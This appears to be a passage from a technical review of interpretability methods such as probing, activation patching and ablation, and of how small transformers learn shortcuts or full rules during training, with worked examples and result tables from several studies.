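Suppose a probe predicts a property from $h = (2, 1)$ using only the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. The component of $h$ along this direction is 2·0.6 + 1·0.8 = 2. Subtracting twice the direction leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$, which has no component along it, so the probe can no longer detect the property. Other directions may still encode the property, so *Amnesic Probing* (2020) repeatedly fits a new probe and removes its direction before measuring how the model's behaviour changes.

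Removing many directions can also destroy unrelated information, so researchers compare the result with that of removing the same number of random directions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that, in two of three cases, removing random directions harmed the main task more than this repeated removal did. Mean projection and LEACE, two newer removal methods, passed the same check.

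Activation patching copies internal values from one run of a network into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the usual procedure. A researcher picks two similar inputs with different answers, runs the network on the first, and saves its internal values. The researcher then runs the network on the second input while overwriting some of its values with the saved ones, and checks whether the output moves towards the first answer. Repeating this at other layers and positions shows where the difference between the inputs affects the output. The copied values tend to be less unnatural than zeros because they come from a real run.

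### Necessity and sufficiency

Knockout and subspace ablation test whether what they remove is necessary for the right answer. Patching can test necessity or sufficiency, depending on its direction. Noising copies values from a corrupted run into a clean one to show which of the replaced values are necessary for the right answer. Denoising copies clean values into a corrupted run to show which are sufficient to restore that answer.

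Suppose a network adds two numbers and stores each in a separate internal value. The clean input is 1, 2, with the answer 3, and the corrupted input is 5, 9, with the answer 14. Noising the first value gives 5 + 2 = 7, and noising the second gives 1 + 9 = 10. Both results are wrong, so both values are necessary. Denoising only the first value gives 10, and denoising only the second gives 7, so neither is sufficient to restore the answer 3. Heimersheim and Nanda compare such cases to an AND gate.

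In an OR gate, either of two parts can produce the answer without the other. Denoising finds both parts, but noising one part at a time finds neither, because the other still works. A network that has learned both a rule and a shortcut could behave like this. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that a successful patch therefore doesn't show that the mechanism it identifies is the only one for a behaviour, and recommends testing in both directions.

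### One attention weight in a bracket network

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, by Sharma, Dawes and Raval, applies all three methods to balanced brackets. The networks have two layers with one head each, and vectors of 16, 32 or 64 numbers. The basic task has 20 bracket types and up to 10 levels of nesting. The main measure is long-distance accuracy, the share of closing brackets predicted correctly when they come at least 10 positions after their partners. This accuracy ranged from 98.2% to 100%.

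In the networks with vectors of 64 numbers, the second layer's head puts a weight of about 0.98 to 0.997 on the last unmatched opening bracket, compared with about 0.013 under uniform attention. Sharma and colleagues used four harder versions of the task to test whether the network needs this attention. Blocking attention to that bracket lowered long-distance accuracy by 0.967 on average, while blocking attention to a random position lowered it by 0.014.

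| Bracket types | Maximum depth | Weight on the matching bracket | Accuracy before blocking | Accuracy after blocking | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 0.986 | 99.99% | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| 30 | 14 | 0.983 | 99.8% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 40 | 10 | 0.990 | 99.9% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| 40 | 18 | 0.983 | 99.9% | 2.7% | 2.5% |

Accuracy falls almost exactly to the level of guessing, so the network seems to have no other way to get the bracket's type. Blocking a random position is a weak control, though, because that position usually has almost no weight. Blocking a weight of 0.98 makes the remaining weights about fifty times larger, and the resulting mixture of irrelevant brackets could cause errors even if the right type were available elsewhere.

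In a patching experiment, Sharma and colleagues changed the type of an opening bracket so that the network predicted the wrong closing bracket. They then copied the vector at the closing position from the clean run into the altered run, at one stage of the computation at a time. This almost never restored the right answer before the second layer's attention step (layer 1, counting from 0), but always did from that step on.

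The perfect recovery is what Sharma and colleagues call an "architectural identity". After the last attention step, the prediction at a position depends only on the vector there, so restoring the whole vector must restore the prediction. The lack of recovery at earlier stages is more informative, because it shows that the correct type had not yet reached the closing position.

### Removing depth and distance

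Probes could also partly decode from these networks the depth (the number of brackets still open) and the distance between two brackets in the tree of nested pairs. In the basic task, the correlation between the probe's output and the true value was 0.67 for depth and 0.35 for distance. Removing the depth directions did not lower accuracy in the harder tasks. The effect of removing distance directions depended on how many Sharma and colleagues removed from the 64-number vectors.

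| Directions removed | Accuracy lost, distance directions | Accuracy lost, random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.301 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| 16 | 0.316 | 0.625 |
| 32 | 0.458 | 0.751 |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that the network doesn't need these directions for its predictions, which fits the results for up to eight directions. Removing 16 or more does considerable damage, although removing random directions does more.

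Another problem is that they fitted the probes to the output of the last layer. If they also removed the directions there, the removal came after both attention steps and could not have changed which bracket the head attends to. When they instead removed the corresponding directions from the queries and keys of the second layer, the weight on the matching bracket dropped by 0.78 to 0.89. Information along these directions therefore helps the head find the right bracket, and the network can do without it only after that.

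The removal may have been incomplete. A probe identified the type of the last unmatched bracket perfectly, yet removing the probe's direction had a much smaller effect than the knockout. The network has to carry this type in its final vectors to predict the closing bracket, so the removal probably left some of the information behind. The same could be true of depth and distance.

### Different solutions from the same architecture

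Sharma and colleagues repeated the main tests on a simple language task. Each sentence has one subject, followed by up to three phrases with distracting nouns, as in "the keys to the cabinet". It ends with a marker where the network must choose a singular or plural verb. Four networks with different random starts reached 99.2–99.4% accuracy. In three, blocking the second layer's attention from the verb marker to the subject reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth also moved some of the information in the first layer, so its accuracy collapsed only when the researchers blocked this attention in both layers. One of the bracket networks likewise did the main lookup in its first layer.

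The networks of Wen and colleagues also had two layers with one head each, but most of their attention maps did not point to the matching bracket. Differences between the tasks could explain this. Wen and colleagues' two bracket types and four levels of nesting allow only 30 different lists of open brackets, while Sharma and colleagues' 20 types and 10 levels allow more than 10 trillion. A head with diffuse attention has to encode the whole list in one vector, from which the feedforward network must extract the last bracket. A head that attends to that bracket doesn't have to encode the list. Sharma and colleagues' training sequences were also much longer, with an average length of 146.5, so diffuse attention would give each bracket very little weight.

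The training set-ups differ too. Sharma and colleagues let the network learn its position vectors, while Wen and colleagues gave it either a single number that grows with position or no position information. Neither comparison isolates one of these factors. Wen and colleagues also compared 40 random starts. Sharma and colleagues tried far fewer, so their results don't show how often training on the larger task leads to the same solution.

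Knockouts would be harder to interpret in a network with diffuse attention. For the prefix "([]", the correct answer depends only on "(". In the uniform-attention solution, however, blocking "[" would leave nothing to cancel "]", which could make the prediction wrong. A position can thus be necessary for a particular computation without containing information the task requires.

### Decodable quantities that the output does not receive

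In the bracket task, the decodable properties were only side information. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, tested quantities that look like steps of the solution. They trained three ten-layer transformers to report one digit of a number $N$ written in base $B$, where $D$ gives the digit's place, counting from 0 on the right:

$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

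For example, 200 = 12·16 + 8, so its digits in base 16 are 12 and 8. With $D = 1$, the formula divides 200 by 16, rounds 12.5 down to 12 and takes the remainder modulo 16, which is 12. The networks reached 99.83% accuracy on combinations of number and base that did not occur in training.

In the test inputs, $D$ comes after $N$ and $B$, so its position can gather information about all three. Linear probes there decoded $B^D$ with an $R^2$ of 1.00 and $N/B^D$ with an $R^2$ of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit. But probes also recovered these quantities quite well from untrained networks, in some cases nearly as well as after training, so the results don't by themselves show that the network divides at this position and sends the result to the output.

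Darade and Thorat first blocked the output positions from attending to $D$ in different sets of layers. Blocking the first layer alone made no difference, but blocking the first two reduced accuracy to 73%, and blocking all ten reduced it to 32%. Blocking only the last six layers left accuracy at 99.75%. The output therefore depends mainly on what the output positions read from $D$ in the early layers.

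They then used patching to find out what information the output positions get by attending to $D$. They ran the network on one input, but whenever an output position attended to $D$, they substituted the key and value vectors from a second input. If the second input differed only in $D$, the network gave the second input's answer in 99.84% of cases. If it differed only in $N$ or only in $B$, the answer never changed.

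Suppose $N$ is 200 in one run and 100 in another, with $B = 16$ and $D = 1$ in both. If the position of $D$ supplied the quotient, replacing its vectors in the run on 200 with those from the run on 100 should change the answer from 12 to 6. Substitutions of this kind never changed the answer, so the output positions evidently take only the value of $D$ from that position and receive $N$ and $B$ by other routes. A search for the necessary attention connections supported this. The networks kept 93.4% accuracy with only about a fifth of the connections considered, and these carried the three inputs mostly separately to the output.

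The training data may help explain why. Darade and Thorat shuffled $N$, $B$ and $D$ into all six possible orders. A transformer that predicts from left to right can combine all three at the position of $D$ only when $D$ comes last, which happens in two of the six orders, but it can combine them at the output in every order. Darade and Thorat did not determine how the output positions produce the digit, so the network may still calculate a quotient there.

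### Attention patterns from a later checkpoint

Ordinary text rarely has a single correct attention pattern to block or supply. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore took the pattern from the same model later in training. They used Pythia language models, which have published copies saved throughout training, in five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random starts each.

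For a prompt such as a repeated list of digits, researchers found the first checkpoint that ranked the correct next token as most likely, and the checkpoint just before it. The probability of the correct token often rose sharply between the two. They then ran the earlier model on the prompt but replaced the attention weights of some heads with the later model's weights. If $S$ and $V$ are the earlier model's attention weights and value vectors, and $S'$ is the later model's attention weights, each of these heads outputs $S'V$ instead of $SV$.

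The researchers chose the heads by replacing one at a time and ranking them by how much each replacement raised the probability of the correct token. Replacing the top 16 together recovered most of the later model's improvement. No single head was responsible for it. In the repetition task, for instance, one head had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token it should copy, and the model needed both.

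This sufficiency test shows that the earlier model could already use the information once it attended to the right positions, much like Spiegel and colleagues' experiment with string reversal. It doesn't show that only these attention patterns would work. Choosing the heads by their effect on the same prompt also favours a large combined effect. However, the top 16 heads for different repetition prompts overlapped more than expected by chance. On average, 23% of the heads in either of two sets were in both, compared with about 5% for random sets.

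Baherwani and colleagues left out heads whose attention to the first token increased from every position. Many heads develop this pattern early in training, and it is hard to relate to a particular task. The researchers also tested only fairly simple abilities in small models, so the result may not extend to more complex ones.

### Replacing one position or all of them

A computation spread over several heads is harder to find by changing one head at a time, and information can also be spread over many positions. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, studied in-context learning, where a language model infers a task from examples in its prompt. Given five examples such as "cat" followed by "CAT", Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct writes the next word in capitals. They tried to switch the model from one task to another by replacing its internal vectors with averages of the vectors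 from prompts for the other task.

Replacing the vector at the last token of the examples did not switch the task in any of the 28 layers, even though a probe at that position identified the task with 100% accuracy from the fifth layer on. Setting the vector to zero in a middle layer did not hurt performance either. These interventions alone would suggest that the position is irrelevant.

Cheng and Zhang changed the outcome by replacing many positions at once at layer 8. In prompts that asked the model to repeat a word, replacing the vectors at all the example outputs made it write the word in capitals in 94% of cases. Replacing every token of the examples raised this to 96%, while replacing only the example inputs had no effect. Across three pairs of tasks that switched well, replacing up to 7 of about 19 output positions succeeded at most 1% of the time, compared with 10% for replacing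 10 positions and 90% for replacing all of them.

Cheng and Zhang interpret this threshold as a sign that every output position contributes necessary information. Redundancy is a simpler explanation. If many positions indicate the same task, changing one does not override the others, and zeroing one does not hurt performance. Adding noise to all the example outputs at once would test this.

Only seven of the 56 ordered pairs of tasks reached a success rate of 50%, and the average over all pairs was 16.7%. Switching worked best between mechanical tasks whose outputs had a similar form. When switching fails between two very different tasks, the example outputs may still contain information about the task, because the copied vectors may not work in the new prompt.

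Adding noise at the first token of the final query in the first half of the network lowered accuracy by 53–100%, but replacing that token's vector never made the model switch tasks. Cheng and Zhang conclude that this position is necessary but not sufficient. But the position also contains part of the word the model has to transform, so noise there could lower accuracy even if the information about the task were elsewhere.

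### Testing groups

If blocking a position has no effect, the network may not use that position, or it may have another way to get the same information. The same ambiguity arises with attention heads. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, three heads help complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three changes the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

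Gong and colleagues search for backup heads by measuring the effect of removing each head, both in the intact model and after removing the three main heads. They rank the heads by how much the effect increases. A known backup head ranked above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method they tried that examines only the intact model.

They describe such backups as dormant until the main heads fail. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts are always active and oppose the main signal, so weakening the signal also weakens their opposition. They tested this by varying a signal gradually instead of deleting it. A backup that switches on should respond only past some threshold, but the responses they measured followed roughly straight lines. Under either explanation, the drop after a single removal can understate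 how much the removed part normally contributes.

For sequence tasks, knowing the rule helps in choosing which groups to block. The table shows whether three mod-2 networks would still predict valid sequences correctly, assuming that blocking a lag removes all access to its digit.

| Blocked lags | Adds lags 1 and 2 | Copies lag 3 | Can do either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
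| 1 and 3 | no | no | no |

A network with still more routes to the answer could predict correctly even in the last test, for example by copying from lag 6. Because the sequence repeats every three steps, the digits match at lags 1 and 4, at lags 2 and 5, and at lags 3 and 6. If only the last six digits are available, blocking lags 1, 3, 4 and 6 leaves two copies of a single digit, which is not enough to determine the target. If blocking a smaller group leaves any sufficient set of positions fully available, the answer can still be computed, so correct predictions don't show that the network normally ignores the blocked positions.

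## Which solution training finds first and what changes it

Interventions can show which positions a trained network reads, but not why training led to that solution instead of another that fits the same sequences. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps that reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are. A solution that lowers the loss early therefore has an advantage over one that lowers it only once all its parts are in place.

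### A long plateau before the right position

Finding the right position can be slow even without a competing solution. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) study a task where the target depends on a single token. The input is a sequence of $T$ random $d$-dimensional vectors $x_1, \dots, x_T$, and the target is $W^* x_T$ for a fixed matrix $W^*$. The network has to learn both to attend to the last token and to multiply it by $W^*$.

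In their simplified network, each position has one attention score, which is the same for every sequence. The network multiplies the weighted average of the tokens by a learned matrix $W$. All scores start at zero, so each position has an attention weight of $1/T$, and $W$ also starts at zero. With very small training steps and large $T$ and $d$, two numbers describe the whole process. One is $w$, which measures how far $W$ has moved in the direction of $W^*$. The other is $\Delta a$, the amount by which the last position's score exceeds the others. If $\tau$ is training time, then near the start

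$$\frac{dw}{d\tau} = \lambda\,(1 + \Delta a), \qquad \frac{d\Delta a}{d\tau} = \lambda\, w, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}\,T}$$

At first $w = 0$, so the attention score doesn't change. Shifting attention can't affect the output while $W$ is zero. The output weights must first partly align with $W^*$, which is slow because the relevant token makes up only $1/T$ of the average. After that, more attention to the last token gives $W$ a clearer signal, and a better $W$ in turn makes attention to that token more useful.

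The solution is $w = \sinh(\lambda\tau)$ and $\Delta a = \cosh(\lambda\tau) - 1$. With these values, the loss is about $1 - \lambda\sinh(2\lambda\tau)$ times its initial value. Setting this equal to $1 - \varepsilon$ gives the time it takes to remove a share $\varepsilon$ of the loss:

$$\tau_\varepsilon \approx \frac{\sqrt{d}\,T}{2}\,\ln\!\big(2\varepsilon\sqrt{d}\,T\big)$$

Zucchet and colleagues leave out the 2 inside the logarithm in their main formula, which makes little difference for long sequences. Doubling the sequence length $T$ makes the plateau last roughly twice as long, as does quadrupling $d$. In simulations of the simplified network, the plateau's duration grew as $T^{0.99}$ and $d^{0.49}$, almost exactly as the formula predicts.

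A standard two-layer transformer, trained on a version of the task where the relevant token could be anywhere and carried a marker, also showed a plateau followed by a sudden drop in loss, but the length of the plateau grew as $T^{0.80}$ and $d^{1.29}$. The theory therefore explains why longer sequences delay learning, but the exact dependence varies with the architecture, the optimiser and the task.

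Repetition shortens the plateau. If the relevant token appears $B$ times in the sequence, it starts with $B$ times as much attention, and the plateau becomes about $B$ times shorter. Repeating the same relevant token across many sequences also shortens the plateau. If the token is a fixed vector with probability $p$ and random otherwise, the plateau shrinks by a factor of about $\sqrt{p^2 d + (1-p)^2}$, which is about 4 for $d = 64$ and $p = 0.5$. The network quickly learns the correct output for the repeated vector, which increases its attention to the right position and helps it learn the rest of $W^*$. This speeds up learning even on test sequences without the repeated vector, although later progress is slower.

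Too much repetition can create a shortcut. In another of their tasks, the network is given a list of pairs such as A 3, B 7, C 1 and a query such as B, for which the answer is 7. Repeating the queried pair within the list made learning up to four times faster. But when the pair occurs at least twice, the network can pick the most frequent value without looking for the query. Networks trained with a lot of repetition learned strategies that failed on lists without repetition. Their accuracy on those lists began to rise only late in training, probably because a few of the training lists had no repetition.

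### Networks that learn only part of a rule

Rules often depend on several positions that matter to different degrees. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, studied a task where the last 12 tokens affect the next one in three groups (lags 1–4, 5–8 and 9–12). Each group has a fixed matrix that converts the group's average into scores for the possible next tokens. A softmax turns the sum of the three groups' scores into probabilities. The nearest group has the largest matrix and so the most influence.

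A one-layer transformer with three heads learned the groups of lags in order of importance. At the start, all three heads attended uniformly. By step 60, they all attended mainly to lags 1–4. By step 300, one head had moved to lags 5–8 while the other two still attended to lags 1–4. By step 1,000, each group had its own head.

The predictions changed in the same order. Yüksel and colleagues trained other transformers that could see only the last 4, 8 or 12 tokens. The full network's predictions came to resemble those of the 4-token network first, then the 8-token one, then the 12-token one. The heads also crowded together and then specialised when the researchers reversed the importance of the groups, so distance does not explain the order. When all groups were equally important, a simplified network learned one group first and then the other two together. If its heads started identical,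 it learned only one group, because identical heads receive identical updates and never separate.

Training completed fewer stages on small datasets. A network trained on 600 sequences attended mostly to the first two groups and gave the third very little weight, even after it had begun to fit noise in the data. So besides learning the rule or a shortcut, a network can learn to read only some of the determining positions, which makes its predictions better than chance but worse than they could be.

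Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, reach a similar conclusion about dataset size from a different task. When they trained a small version of the language model BERT on datasets of different sizes, heads that track grammatical relations appeared fairly abruptly once the dataset was large enough. In a simplified model that they could analyse mathematically, heads learned the strongest feature first and weaker ones only with more data. With little data and weak regularisation (a penalty on large weights), heads could also differ only because each fitted different noise, so distinct attention patterns are not evidence that the heads do different useful jobs.

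A network can learn the task of Yüksel and colleagues in stages because each group improves the predictions by itself. Linear recurrences don't allow this kind of partial progress. When the rule adds the last three values modulo 127, any two of them leave all 127 answers equally likely, so a network that reads only those two predicts no better than one that reads none.

### Finding a subset of bits

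Baherwani and colleagues studied how hard it is to find the right positions when finding only some of them doesn't improve predictions. In their linear-map task, each sequence has 16 random bits followed by 16 output bits. Each output bit is the parity (the sum modulo 2) of three of the random bits. Different output bits use different sets of three, but these sets stay fixed throughout a training run.

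A one-layer transformer with eight heads learned this task one output bit at a time. The loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped sharply each time the network learned another bit. During one drop, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, two heads shifted from nearly uniform attention to the bits that determine one output, and their attention entropy fell abruptly. Networks with different random starts learned the output bits in different orders.

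Whether the network could learn a parity depended on the length of the input and the number of bits in the parity. With 8 input bits, it could learn parities of any size. With 16, parities of about half the bits were hard to learn. With 32, it could learn almost nothing within 10,000 steps except to copy a single bit or take the parity of all 32.

Sparsity alone is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. The number of possible subsets is a better, though still rough, measure. There are 560 ways to choose 3 bits out of 16, 12,870 ways to choose 8 out of 16 and about 601 million ways to choose 16 out of 32, but only one way to choose all 32.

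When Baherwani and colleagues added a constant to the attention scores of the correct bits, the network learned the task smoothly and almost immediately. Computing the parity was evidently easy once the network attended to those bits.

The second task uses cellular automata, rows of coloured cells that change step by step. A lookup table determines each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. The table is one of 256 and can differ between sequences, so the network has to infer it from the earlier rows. The relevant cells are always three adjacent cells in the previous row, but longer rows move them further back in the sequence and add more irrelevant cells.

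The plateau lasted longer for longer rows, and with 512 cells, a four-layer transformer made no progress in 10,000 steps. Adding a constant to the attention scores of the correct cells reduced the plateau to about 100 steps, regardless of row length. This suggests that finding those cells was the main obstacle, although longer rows also meant fewer sequences in each training batch. Changing the number of lookup tables or colours did not affect the length of the plateau.

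More heads helped in both tasks, perhaps because training can try a different pattern in each head. MLP-Mixer, which learns fixed weights for combining positions instead of computing them from queries and keys, learned the linear map about ten times faster than a transformer. It did worse on the automata, probably because it had to learn the same three-cell pattern separately for every position.

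### How an easier solution takes over

A network that has found a shortcut may never get past the loss plateau that precedes the intended solution, because examples the shortcut already predicts well have little effect on the weights. With cross-entropy loss, if the network gives the right answer a probability of $p$, the gradient on that answer's logit has size $1 - p$. An example with $p = 0.99$ therefore has about a hundredth of the influence of one with $p$ near 0.

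If the network has learned a shortcut with delay 1, only the first prediction in each sequence still provides a training signal for learning the rule. With longer delays, the shortcut cannot make as many of the predictions, which may be why networks on such tasks went on to learn the rule or learned it directly. The generator models trained on many moduli likewise began by copying whole cycles and learned a general method only much later.

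The shortcuts for recurrences use older values than the rule does, but a shortcut can also rely on the most recent item. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) demonstrates this with path-star graphs, where several separate paths lead away from one central node. The network receives the shuffled edges, the central node, and a goal at the end of one path, and must output the path to the goal.

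Suppose the centre is 5, the two paths are 5, 8, 3, 7 and 5, 1, 9, 4, and the goal is 4. To choose between 8 and 1 as the first step, the network has to trace the path back from 4 to 9 to 1. The later steps are much easier because the network receives the correct nodes so far during training. Given 5, 1, it only has to find the edge that starts at 1 to get 9.

Bachmann and Nagarajan call this lookup a "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. The lookup requires only the previous node and one edge, whereas the backward trace requires the goal and several edges, so reading fewer positions is a sign of the shortcut in this task.

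Transformers and Mamba models, which use a different architecture, all fitted a training set of 200,000 graphs. On new graphs of the same shape, they found the right path about as often as random guessing would, or $1/d$ of the time for $d$ paths. The errors came from the first step. When given a random first step, the networks almost always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. The exceptions were graphs with many paths, where training was difficult.

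The explanation is that the networks learn the lookup quickly, after which only the first step could still train them to trace the path. Suppose the trace takes $l$ steps and the network has $C$ candidate operations for each. Only one of the $C^l$ combinations is right (one in 100,000 when $C = 10$ and $l = 5$), and a combination with a single mistake does no better than guessing. This informal argument assumes that partly correct combinations never lower the loss.

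Two changes to the training support this explanation. When the networks had to output the path backwards from the goal, every step became a simple lookup, and even small networks trained from scratch learned the task. The second change replaced the revealed nodes with uninformative tokens, which made the lookup impossible. Most networks then failed to fit even the training data, but on some of the easier graphs, networks learned the task and generalised. Accuracy rose first at the later nodes, as expected if the network works back from the goal.

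### Smaller versions of the hard step

In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) agrees that the lookup absorbs most of the training signal but argues that this is not the only cause of the failure. Small transformers also failed to learn the standard task in Frydenlund's experiments, even on nine-node graphs and with new graphs generated throughout training.

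Some changes made the task learnable while leaving the lookup available. One was to name a random node on the correct path as the target during training, rather than always naming the last node. If that node is close to the centre, the network has to trace back only a step or two. Mixing paths of different lengths also helped. Frydenlund concludes that the network needs training examples that contain smaller versions of the full trace, and that preventing the lookup is not essential.

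This fits Bachmann and Nagarajan's account because the lookup removes signals from which the network could have learned the trace, and the shorter traces restore some of them. Hiding some of the revealed nodes, which Frydenlund also tried, blocks the lookup and requires the network to find a later node by tracing only part of the way back from the goal.

Another experiment suggests that the difficulty lies in tracing a path rather than choosing one. Frydenlund trained networks to list the first and last nodes of every path as pairs before giving the answer. The networks learned which nodes belonged in the list but usually could not match the first node of a path with its last, and only 4 of 80 runs solved the task.

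None of the remedies worked well on larger graphs, and they were also sensitive to the set-up. Naming a random node as the target succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs with a fixed dataset and other settings closer to the original experiment.

### The middle digits of a product

A network can also get stuck when its errors still produce a strong training signal. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing down intermediate steps. They wrote the digits in reverse order, so that the units came first. If $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the digits of the two numbers, counting from 0, digit $k$ of the product follows from a running sum:

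$$\hat{c}_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + \left\lfloor \frac{\hat{c}_{k-1}}{10} \right\rfloor, \qquad c_k = \hat{c}_k \bmod 10$$

For 12 × 34, the first running sum is 2·4 = 8, which gives the last digit, 8. The second is 2·3 + 1·4 = 10, which gives the next digit, 0, and carries 1. The third is 1·3 + 1 = 4, so the product is 408. When both numbers have four digits, the middle digits of the product combine more products than the others, and they also depend on the carries from all the lower digits.

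A two-layer network trained on 80,800 examples predicted about 81% of the digits correctly but less than 1% of the whole products. It learned $c_0$, $c_1$ and $c_7$ first, then $c_2$, but never $c_3$ to $c_6$. A 12-layer network failed in the same way. Bai and colleagues changed one input digit at a time and measured the effect on each output digit to see which input digits the two-layer network used. The middle output digits depended much less than they should on the earlier input digits.

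The middle digits still had large errors and by then produced almost all of the updates, so the cause can't be a missing training signal. Those updates did not lead the network to learn the long-range links it needed. Its answers are usually wrong, so its solution is also not a shortcut in the sense of another way to get the right answer.

Bai and colleagues mention a fine-tuned model with two billion parameters that reached 95% on multiplication when trained on questions and answers alone. The small architecture could also multiply accurately. They trained an identical network on examples that included the intermediate calculation, and removed a few tokens of it after each pass through the data until only the question and answer remained. This network got every test product right. In its first layer, heads attended to pairs of digits and stored information about their products at intermediate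 positions. The second layer then collected that information.

The researchers also tried a more direct remedy, an auxiliary loss that trained two heads in the second layer to predict the running sum $\hat{c}_k$ at each output digit. With this loss, the network learned the outer digits first and the inner ones later, ending with $c_5$, and reached 99% accuracy. The method requires knowing the right intermediate quantity in advance, and the running sum helps only with multiplication.

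### More weight on the first prediction

A delayed shortcut cannot make the first prediction, so Chen and colleagues gave that prediction 40 times the usual weight in the loss. In a sequence with 13 predictions, this raises its share of the total weight from 1/13 (8%) to 40/52 (77%).

For order-3 rules with delays of 1 and 3, this removed the phase in which the network relied on the shortcut, and its accuracy over the whole sequence became consistent with the original rule. However, the network took longer to generalise at later positions, where the shortcut would have been an easier way to get the right answer.

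A researcher can use this method without knowing the shortcut's formula, as long as they know that the first prediction comes too early for the shortcut to work. But extra weight on that prediction helps only if the network can learn from it. In the multiplication task, for example, the digits that the network could not learn already made up most of the loss.

Training on four unlabelled order-2 rules at once had failed, so Chen and colleagues also tried introducing the rules one by one while continuing to train on the earlier ones. With this method, a two-layer network learned five rules and a four-layer network learned ten. Adding a new rule could temporarily reduce accuracy on an old one.

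Adding a little data from a second rule could stop a network from generalising, while adding more could help. A network trained on 30% of the possible sequences from one rule generalised, but it failed to generalise when the researchers added 5% of the sequences from a second rule. In one case, 30% of the data for a rule was not enough by itself but was enough when the network also saw 50% of the data for the other rule.

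### More examples that fit the shortcut

Most attempts to prevent a shortcut reduce the number of training examples on which it works, but Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found that increasing that number can work better. They trained networks to classify the sum of five whole numbers from 0 to 19 as odd or even. The shortcut was to classify the largest number instead. For 3, 7, 2, 12, 4, both the sum and the largest number are even. If the last number is 5 instead, the sum is odd and the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

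The experiment varied the share of training sequences on which the shortcut gives the right answer, and tested the networks only on sequences where it fails. The table shows the percentage of 30 random starts that reached perfect accuracy on this test at some point.

| Training sequences that fit the shortcut | One layer, one head | Two layers, one head | Two layers, two heads |
|---|---|---|---|
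| 50% | 33% | 10% | 0% |
| 70% | 7% | 27% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 53% | 77% |

When 90% of sequences fit the shortcut, the two-layer networks learned it first, so their test accuracy fell almost to zero. Many then learned to add up all the numbers, after a few hundred to more than 10,000 passes through the data. Most one-layer networks never learned more than the shortcut.

Chou and Hoang propose that the shortcut becomes saturated. Once the network gets the 90% of examples right with high confidence, they produce almost no updates, and the remaining 10% dominate training. By the end of training in the two-layer, two-head networks, updates from the 10% were on average 17 times as large as those from the 90%. Chou and Hoang call this evidence correlational because they did not change the size of the updates directly.

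Saturation cannot explain all their results. In another task, the answer was the sum modulo 3 and the shortcut was the first number modulo 3. Two-layer, two-head networks generalised in 93% of runs when the shortcut was right on 15% of the training sequences and in 90% when it was right on half. They never generalised when it was right on a third, the rate expected by chance. A network that uses only the first number can be right at most about half the time in any of these conditions, so the shortcut cannot bring the loss close to zero on most examples.

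Another explanation is that any correlation between a single number and the answer lets the network make partial progress, which a parity or a sum modulo 3 otherwise doesn't allow.

The benefit can also be temporary. With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of 30 two-layer, two-head networks reached perfect accuracy at the 90% share, but 15 of them later fell back almost to the shortcut. A second layer did not always help. When the shortcut was the largest number modulo 3, the best one-layer network generalised in 50% of runs and the best two-layer network in 27%.

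The method needs some examples where the shortcut fails. In recurrences, the early predictions play a similar role, but a small share of them does not guarantee that a network will stop relying on the shortcut. A shortcut with delay 1 leaves about 8% of the predictions in a 16-item sequence unsolved, close to the 10% in this experiment, yet the networks trained on those sequences kept relying mainly on the shortcut.

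### Building the positions into the attention

If researchers know which positions matter, they can build this information into the network. Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Transformers Logical*, add a learnable matrix $M$ to the attention scores:

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}} + \log \sigma(M)\right)$$

Here $Q$ and $K$ contain the queries and keys, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The logarithm of that value is never positive, so the mask can only lower a score. At the start of training, $M$ has large entries for the connections that the task needs and small ones for the rest.

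One test is the parity of two inputs, each 1 or −1, where the answer is the product of the inputs. Suppose the training data never contain −1 and −1 together. The formula $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ then fits every training example but gives −3 instead of 1 for the missing pair. Standard transformers learned a simple rule of this kind and got every unseen input wrong, while transformers with the mask got them all right.

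Ma and colleagues also tried two methods of choosing starting values for the query and key matrices to produce the same attention patterns. The table gives the range of the two methods' average results over five random starts.

| Task | Standard | Pattern in the starting weights | Pattern in the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of two inputs, unseen inputs | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Majority of three inputs, unseen inputs | 60% | 64–70% | 100% |
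| Three-digit multiplication, trained on 3% of pairs | 6.5% | about 10% | 77.5% |
| Three-digit addition, trained on 0.4% of pairs | 1.0% | 1.1–2.1% | 60.4% |

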